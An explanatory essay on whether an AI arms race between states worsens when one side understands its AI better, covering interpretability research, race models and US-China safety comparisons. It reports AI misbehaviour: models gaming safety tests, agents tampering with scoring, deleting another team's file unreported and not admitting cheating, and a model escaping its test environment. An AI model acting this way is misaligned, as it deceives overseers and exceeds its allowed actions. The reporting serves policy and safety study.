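# Whether an AI arms race between states gets worse when one side's AI is more interpretable than the other's

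## The question and the terms needed to judge it

An AI arms race is a competition between states to be the first to build or the quickest to use AI systems that would change the balance of power between them. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell why an AI system does what it does, from its internal workings or from the reasoning it writes out. Rival states may differ in how interpretable their AI is, as they differ in chips or talent, and it isn't obvious whether such a difference eases the race or makes it worse.

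The question is whether an AI arms race becomes more dangerous because only one state can explain its system's behaviour. Suppose two states, a few months apart in the race, each test a system for defending military networks, and both systems switch off a log that records their own actions. Engineers in one state trace the cause to training, where the system was rewarded for speed and logging slowed it down, so they change the training. Engineers in the other state can see only that the log was switched off. They can penalise the behaviour until it stops, but they won't know whether they removed the cause or only made it harder to spot.

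Policy writers have begun to treat safety as something states compete over. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, observes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, presents interpretability as a national advantage worth pursuing, which implies that some states will have less of it than others.

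### Two opposite answers

On the hopeful view, the more careful side can lead safely and reassure its rival. The best-known argument that it can lead safely is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. If the United States and its allies hold a clear lead, he argues, they can use part of it to learn to see inside their systems before they build the most powerful ones, and even one or two years might be enough. If the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, he expects geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and that safety talks with China will go best while the United States is well ahead.

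Anthropic competes in this race, and the argument favours its own side. A bigger limitation is that the argument concerns a lead in capability, which the leader can then use to understand its AI better. It doesn't cover a state that understands its AI better than its rival does but has no lead in capability.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) covers ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. This would do little to reassure rivals unless they can check that the model follows those documents.

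A gap in interpretability could make the race more harmful in several ways. A government that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, because it thinks that if one of them is going to deploy, it should be the safer side. This incentive, the saviour premium, would add to a pressure that exists even when neither side thinks its own AI is safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, and finds that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe restrains neither side, because each would suffer the same harm no matter who caused it.

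A rival may also exploit the careful side. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In that model, domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one, so a state that pauses for safety loses relative security if its opponent keeps going. A rival that sees the other side about to gain both great power and firm control over that power may also decide out of fear not to wait. Patell and Guest point out that this could happen even if the feared capability is technically impossible, since the rival acts on what it perceives.

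All of these mechanisms are plausible. Much of the disagreement comes from using "more interpretable" to mean three different things.

### What "more interpretable" can mean

Self-understanding is how well a state understands its own AI systems. The engineers who traced the missing log had this kind of understanding. It is private by default, because a laboratory can know a great deal about its models without publishing any of it.

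Visibility is how much a rival can see of a state's AI systems and progress, whether or not the state wants it to. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets any foreign intelligence service study the model directly. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies often do this, though they seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. Spying and leaks also increase visibility. But a rival can misread what it sees. Patell and Guest recount that when DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

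Verifiability is how much a state can prove to a rival about its own AI systems. By publishing a model's weights, a state can prove something about that model, but not about whatever is running in a closed data centre. To prove more, it would have to let inspectors in. This creates the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets whose exposure weakens the inspected state.

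"More interpretable" is ambiguous when comparing two states' AI. One state could understand its models well and show them to nobody, while its rival gives away models that it barely understands, and neither could prove to the other that it had nothing stronger in reserve. An intelligence analyst who takes the rival's openness as a sign of good control will misjudge how likely that rival is to have an accident, because a state can let others examine its models without understanding them itself.

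### Why understanding an AI does not align it

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Good behaviour doesn't establish alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that training rewards a system for what it does, but its reasons remain largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The system may therefore act quite differently once it is in use. Leading systems can also frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

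Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal structure. Amodei compares developers to gardeners, who set the conditions for growth but don't choose the exact structure that results. He hopes for something like a medical scan of that structure. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model; he thought even a small model might contain a billion. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, though the teams knew in advance that the model had a flaw.

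Interpretability is different from alignment. A state might see clearly that its system is working towards the wrong goal but have no reliable way to correct it. Another state might have a well-aligned system thanks to a training method that works for reasons nobody there understands. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) formally defines alignment by how biased a system is on average, and interpretability by how uncertain people remain about that bias. The two can trade off against each other. For example, a sailor can steer more easily by a compass that is known to point three degrees east of north than by one that is right on average but wanders unpredictably.

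Better interpretability can make a state more or less cautious in the race. If two states have equally flawed AI and only one has found the flaw, that state has a reason to wait, while the other may go ahead because it doesn't know about the flaw. But if a state examines its AI and finds no flaw, it gains a reason to hurry.

### Building more of a weapon and building a new one first

The word "race" covers two kinds of contest. One is an arms build-up, in which states accumulate more of a weapon they already know how to make, as Britain and Germany did with warships before the First World War. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a traditional definition based on abnormal growth in military spending, meaning more than 10 per cent a year, and sometimes as much as 25, against a historical norm of 4 or 5. Military AI fell far short of that. One estimate put US defence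 spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is old, but newer ones would not by themselves justify calling the contest an arms race, since private companies do most of the investing in AI and most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

A technology race is a contest to be first with something new and risky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes it from a build-up by the kind of danger. A build-up mainly risks war and wasted money, while in a technology race the work itself can cause a disaster that affects everyone. Such a disaster may be much less likely than war but much larger, and states have more control over it because they can go slower and test more.

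The United States faced that choice with the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

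Interpretability matters most in a technology race, where not understanding how the technology works is itself a source of danger. It is not certain that the United States and China are in such a race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Brookings's *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* raises the more basic problem of how to measure who is ahead.

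Formal models set that difficulty aside and assume a ranking. The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the laggard is the state behind. At near-parity, the gap is so small that either side could win. Both face a safety-performance trade-off, the choice between making a system safer and making it more capable or ready sooner. The trade-off is an assumption about the technology and could be false. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) allows that alignment might be possible without meaningfully reducing performance, in which case much of the temptation to cut corners would disappear.

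How tempted a state is to take shortcuts depends on how much it gains from them. That gain depends partly on decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the race. When decisiveness is low, the state that is behind can still win by luck, but when it is very high, the better performer almost always wins, so even a shortcut that improves performance slightly can decide the race.

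Enmity is how much worse a state finds a rival's safe victory than its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) measures it on a scale from 0, where the state doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, a rival's safe victory is halfway between a disaster and the state's own safe victory. Enmity would exceed 1 for a state that preferred a disaster to its rival's safe victory, but the paper's model excludes that case.

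Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state and keep that position. Nobody knows whether AI can provide one, and a nuclear-armed rival would be very hard to disarm. But the fear alone could provoke a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects its rival to be too strong later.

Safety work can also increase danger through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer, as when a driver fits better brakes and then speeds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which some safety improvements raise the total danger because states respond by deploying more powerful and riskier versions of the technology than they otherwise would.

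### What would count as worse

A race can get worse by causing more accidents, from a malfunctioning weapon to a permanent loss of human control over AI, or by making war more likely. It can also get worse if development becomes faster and less careful, which does no immediate harm but makes later accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues also list being overtaken as a danger of racing. That is bad for one side and good for the other, so it doesn't make the race as a whole worse, though fear of it drives much of what both sides do.

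Careless development is easier to observe than the disasters it might lead to. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than from competition with a foreign rival.

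*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and could develop safely or unsafely. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one, and falling behind also predicted unsafe moves. After accounting for these two factors, players' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices. The findings are exploratory and come from a game rather than from governments, but they suggest that one careless state can make a careful one less careful.

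Different kinds of harm can move in opposite directions. If a leader gets so far ahead that the laggard gives up, accidents may become rarer because the leader has time to test, while war may become more likely because the laggard can foresee the consequences. Asking only whether the gap is "dangerous" misses this difference. The timing of the greatest risks is also disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes debate over whether they come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

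Anyone judging a real pair of rivals must first establish which side understands its AI better, because the reputations of both may be wrong. The next questions are how close the two are in capability and how much each can see of the other's AI, since a state reacts to the gap it perceives. Those answers are needed to judge what the better-aligned side will do with its advantage and whether the weaker side would respond with attack or sabotage. Armed forces need a separate look, because two of them may demand different amounts of explanation before they will use the same kind of system. Decisions about whether to share safety methods with a rival, and how much access to give its inspectors, come last.

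## Finding out which side understands its AI better

There is no agreed way to measure how well a developer understands its own AI. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests creating standard measures of interpretability but says this may be premature. It also describes as doubtful that anyone could rank companies' efforts, even if the law made them disclose how they use interpretability before a release. An analyst comparing the United States with China therefore has to infer the answer from research papers, the models themselves and tests.

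### What developers know about their own models

Even the best developers understand only fragments of their models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because the model stores more concepts in a list than the list has numbers. To separate them, researchers train a second network to rewrite each list as the sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. These patterns are the features that Amodei counted in the millions. Researchers label a feature by looking at which texts activate it, then check the label by turning the feature up or down and seeing how the model's answers change. The dictionary is never complete, and a label is still a guess, so a feature that seems to detect lying may respond to something that often accompanies lies.

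Features show which concepts are active, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. To find that out, researchers trace circuits. They run a single prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and remove weak links until a person can read the diagram. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), asking the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had identified the state as a step towards its answer. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the prompts were short. An AI agent that works for hours on a military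 network produces far more text than anyone could trace this way.

A much easier method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the model may leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and one experiment can't establish that Chinese models disclose more of what influences them. The results do suggest that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is harmless, whichever side built it.

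A model's written reasoning can still reveal that it has recognised a safety test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found Chinese models had gone within months from hardly ever recognising safety tests to recognising them almost as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as another model that could recognise tests. Any rise in Chinese safety scores over those months could therefore reflect models getting better at recognising tests.

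### Comparing the research

Published research gives a rough idea of who is working on such methods. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, on evidence collected up to June. One of the six graded areas covers technical safety research and plans for controlling very powerful AI. In that area, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, while the other six failed, including the American companies Meta and xAI. The American lead here therefore belongs to three companies. Some of the experts also had doubts about interpretability itself, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

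Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia's monthly count had reached 57 by April 2026. The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 over the same period of about two years. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, whereas in the United States much of the best-known interpretability work comes from the companies that build the leading models. A university group can explain a published model well without the developer ever using its findings.

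These counts cover safety research in general, not just interpretability. They also can't show who is ahead without an American count made by the same rules. Even with one, paper counts measure willingness to publish. A company could keep its best diagnostic tools secret for commercial reasons, and a military laboratory would almost certainly keep its own secret.

Official priorities are another clue, but they can go out of date within a year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. According to *AI Safety in China*, China's AI regulator was flagging the same risk by September 2026.

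A better test of how well each side understands its own AI would be whether its engineers can predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. If they understand the model, their predictions should be more accurate than those of outsiders who know only its past behaviour. Neither country's developers regularly publish a record of such predictions.

### What each side can see of the other

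China tends to be more open with its AI models than the United States, although people usually think of the United States as the more open society. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how China has embraced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. There are exceptions on both sides, and the American chipmaker Nvidia, for example, publishes open-weight models.

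An American analyst who has a Chinese model's weights can run it in private as often as necessary, read all of its reasoning, remove its safeguards and look for features inside it. In 2025 the San Francisco company Goodfire trained feature-finding tools on DeepSeek's R1. Outsiders may therefore come to understand parts of a Chinese model better than its makers do.

Governments are already studying these models. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American state institutes reported on how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models that the institutes did not name.

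The next version shows how open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check such figures until the weights came out in November. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested the model on simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that it matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three of them. Moonshot may well have reduced the model's hacking skills as it said, but the model was still a capable hacker.

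A Chinese analyst can't do this with the best American models, and even ordinary access may be unreliable. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended under export-control rules within days of its public release in June 2026. The Chinese analyst does have long technical reports, safety policies and a great deal of published research on the American side. The American analyst has the Chinese models themselves, but less documentation for them.

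### What open weights leave out

A downloaded model doesn't come with its training data or a record of what the developer rewarded, so an analyst may find a strange behaviour and be unable to tell where it came from. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, finds that DeepSeek explains some of how it acquired training data but doesn't make clear which data it collected itself from the web and which came from existing datasets.

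The published version may also not be the strongest one. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricted some capabilities in the public release of its model M4 and offers them separately to a limited group of domestic research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. The company says that in tests M4 found previously unknown software flaws and could chain them to break out of its test environment. Ma writes for a state newspaper, which presents the restriction as responsible conduct, and it may be, but it also means that a foreign analyst who downloads M4 is studying a reduced version. Ma also reports that leading Chinese firms are delaying the release of their newest weights, so that version may also be old.

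Outsiders know least about military systems. American officials accuse leading Chinese firms of military ties, which Alibaba and the developer Z.ai deny. Open weights don't reveal what an army is running, because it can retrain a public model on secret data and never publish the result. American developers don't always know how their own models are used either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei, asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. Even if a state understands a model, that understanding may not carry over to the version its armed forces have adapted.

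### What each side can prove

American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones, but publishing a claim doesn't prove it. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's results for the American and Chinese companies, with overall scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
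| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- |

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. In June none of the three Chinese companies had one. Ma reports that DeepSeek has since published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, so its F grade is partly out of date. The American frameworks give less assurance than their length suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model neared a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A rival government reading these documents would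 learn that companies can change their promises under pressure, when it would most want to rely on them.

Published test results are scarcer in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The count covers only published results, so the companies could have tested many more models in private. It doesn't include American companies. The leading American developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and known faults, with each major model, but the company chooses the tests and writes the card.

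The law accounts for part of the difference in what each country discloses about its AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. China's 2023 rules require developers to assess and register many public AI services, but the filings go to the regulator, so a Chinese model may have passed official tests that foreigners never see. A high score on those tests could also partly reflect obedience to censors, because the standards cover political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety would count as unsafe in freer societies.

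China has its own state-backed testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, invites companies to submit models and has found high risks in some (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). It leaves most of the results anonymous. The testing helps the regulator and perhaps the companies, but a foreign government can't use an anonymous result to judge a particular developer. Chinese authorities have also begun building a national safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

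Outside testing is hard to arrange even between companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* records that Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, has suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's evaluation results. That would require each government to trust tests run by the other's institutions, and treaty inspection would require even more.

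### Tests that put both countries' models side by side

Gray Swan, a private AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Testers run each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments and repeat every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary to finish the job. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

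OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. But the two worst models were American and closed. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

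The best American developers did far better than the Chinese ones in the test, but the worst American models did worse than any Chinese model. Scores also varied widely within a single company, with Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranging from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. Small differences mean little because the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

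The spread within China can be just as wide. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that in November 2025 the testing company Holistic AI measured how well models resisted attempts to prompt them into producing harmful content. MiniMax's M2 resisted every attempt, level with Claude 4.5 and slightly ahead of GPT-4.5 at 97 per cent. DeepSeek's model resisted 87 per cent, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42 per cent and an Alibaba model 32 per cent. All these models are now old, but on that test scores differed more between Chinese companies than between countries.

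The safety index shows a similar pattern. Its five American companies average 1.78 points and its three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one point, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart. An analyst judging how careful the United States is therefore needs to know whose model its government or armed forces would use in a crisis. If they would use xAI's, the national average would be badly misleading.

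None of these tests measures interpretability directly, because a developer can reduce its agents' cheating without understanding why they cheat. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat on harder tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it.

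### Interpretability as a national advantage

The American case for leading in interpretability is largely that understanding AI would help the government use it. The Federation of American Scientists memo begins with a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt unreliable or unpredictable AI systems and that Congress will not fund them. If engineers could see inside a system, they could correct its outdated facts, remove secrets it had memorised and block attempts to get around its safeguards. The government could then deploy powerful AI in intelligence and defence with more confidence than its adversaries. The memo recommends federal funding for research and agreements under which interpretability researchers would help agencies look for weaknesses in high-stakes systems. It also recommends that procurement officials count opacity against a system when they compare bids.

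According to the memo, current techniques for editing a model's knowledge or making it forget something can damage its performance. The memo also cites projections that reliable understanding could take five to ten years, and forecasts that AI with general human-level abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, the advantage would come too late for the decisions that matter most.

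China stated a related aim earlier. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which set out to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, included highly interpretable AI among its research goals. The country's main science foundation later set up a major programme on explainable and general AI methods. Much of this concerned making AI work better, and the 2017 plan predates today's language models. Still, both countries have presented interpretability as a way to get ahead, so an analyst shouldn't take a government's spending on it as a sign that it intends to go slowly.

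## Judging whether near-equality makes the race safer

When two rivals are equally strong, each has reason to hesitate before attacking the other, but each can also see that one safety shortcut would put it ahead. Equality might therefore make war less likely and accidents more likely. Theorists of AI races have mostly studied the accidents, while scholars of international relations have mostly studied the wars, and there is disagreement within both groups.

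### The basic race model

In the simplest model of an AI race, by Armstrong and colleagues, each state has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a state down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the state with the higher score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

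A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. If its enmity is 0.9, it values the rival's safe victory at 0.1.

Suppose that both states know each other's capability, the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.9. The leader would like to choose a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could then overtake by choosing just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40 per cent chance of a victory worth 1, or about 0.4 on average. If it doesn't overtake, it gets a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.1, or 0.05 on average, so it chooses the lower safety level. The leader can foresee this and lowers its own safety, and the laggard then has to go lower still to overtake.

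The descent stops when overtaking no longer benefits the laggard. Overtaking gives it the leader's safety minus the gap, because it has to be that much more careless to win. Holding back gives it the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). The two are equal when the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity. Since safety can't exceed 1, the full result is:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (gap ÷ enmity)

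With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.11 and the chance of disaster is 89 per cent. The table also shows results for other gaps and a lower enmity.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety (enmity 0.9) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.9) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 0.9 | 1 | none | none |

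A close race is dangerous in this model because a laggard just behind the leader can win by being only slightly more careless. To stay ahead, the leader has to take so much risk that the laggard would not find it worthwhile to take even more. The laggard therefore never wins, and every disaster results from the risks the leader takes to stay ahead.

The model probably exaggerates the danger of a very small gap. In the top row, where the gap is zero, disaster is certain even if the two states hardly care who wins, because the model assumes that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Similarly, if every driver will cross the road to save a penny, two petrol stations on the same corner will keep undercutting each other until neither makes a profit. If some drivers didn't bother to cross, prices would fall less. Luck has the same effect in a race between AI projects, because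 a slightly higher score doesn't guarantee a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous.

The gap in the formula is between the two strongest competitors, whoever they are. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each competitor's capability is drawn at random. If the draws range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.9, their formula gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster with two competitors and 81 per cent with five, because the top two are likely to be closer in a larger field. Several companies compete at the front in the United States, so a wide gap between the countries may do little to slow the leading company if its nearest rival is also American.

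Both competitors face the same trade-off between safety and performance in this model, but that could change if one understood its own AI better than the other. Suppose the leader's engineers understand their AI so well that they give up only half as much speed for a given level of safety. The paper doesn't cover this case, but by the same reasoning, with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety rises from 0.11 to 0.25, which still leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If the laggard has this advantage instead, the leader's safety drops slightly, to about 0.105, because the laggard can now overtake at less risk to itself.

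### A laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a different conclusion about what happens when the laggard catches up. It models when states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard cuts corners to try to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

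Keeping a hostile rival just behind could be more dangerous than letting it draw level, because a rival that is narrowly losing may have little to lose by taking risks. For example, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward, which it wouldn't do if the scores were level, because losing by two is hardly worse than losing by one.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, exact equality is the worst position. Which model fits a real pair of states may depend on what each state wants from the race. A state that mainly fears domination can relax once it has caught up, but one that wants to dominate still has reason to keep racing. Governments rarely admit to wanting dominance, so analysts have to guess, and they should be wary of any confident claim that a closer race would be safer or more dangerous.

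### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a simpler choice. Each can race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but racing improves its chances. If a state wins after racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

That 15 per cent is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which the typical estimate for human extinction was often around 5 per cent, but 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. Respondents were asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much risk a race adds compared with a pause, which is the estimate required for the model.

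The result also depends on how much a state gains by winning, how far luck decides the winner, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. Roussel and colleagues do, which makes restraint easier to justify. They find four outcomes:

- In "Preemption", both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues describe this as the dominant outcome near parity.
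- In "Trust", each state would pause if it were sure that the other would, but would race otherwise.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader expects to win even at a slower pace, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful opponent.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

The next table shows the outcomes calculated from the paper's formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. The harm from a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

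| Cost of catastrophe | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 20 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

In the middle row, where a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, equal rivals can sustain a pause if they trust each other, which complicates the idea that near-equality means racing. A gap of 0.1 rules out such a pause. The laggard now expects to lose a slow contest and has more to gain by racing, so it races, and the leader then races too.

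At a gap of 0.3, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's restraint and wins about 18 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. The total risk is therefore just under 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race. By pausing, the leader gives up some of its chance of winning but makes both countries safer.

Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in the race. In the table's setting, equal rivals can sustain a pause once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of victory. If luck matters twice as much, that threshold drops to about 0.8. Making the prize 30 per cent smaller has almost the same effect.

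Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, although real governments can change course from month to month. They also assume that racing carries the same risk for both states. A state that understood its AI well might estimate its own risk at 5 per cent and its rival's at 30 per cent, but the model cannot represent that difference. They leave differing beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be to future work.

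### Whether equality prevents war

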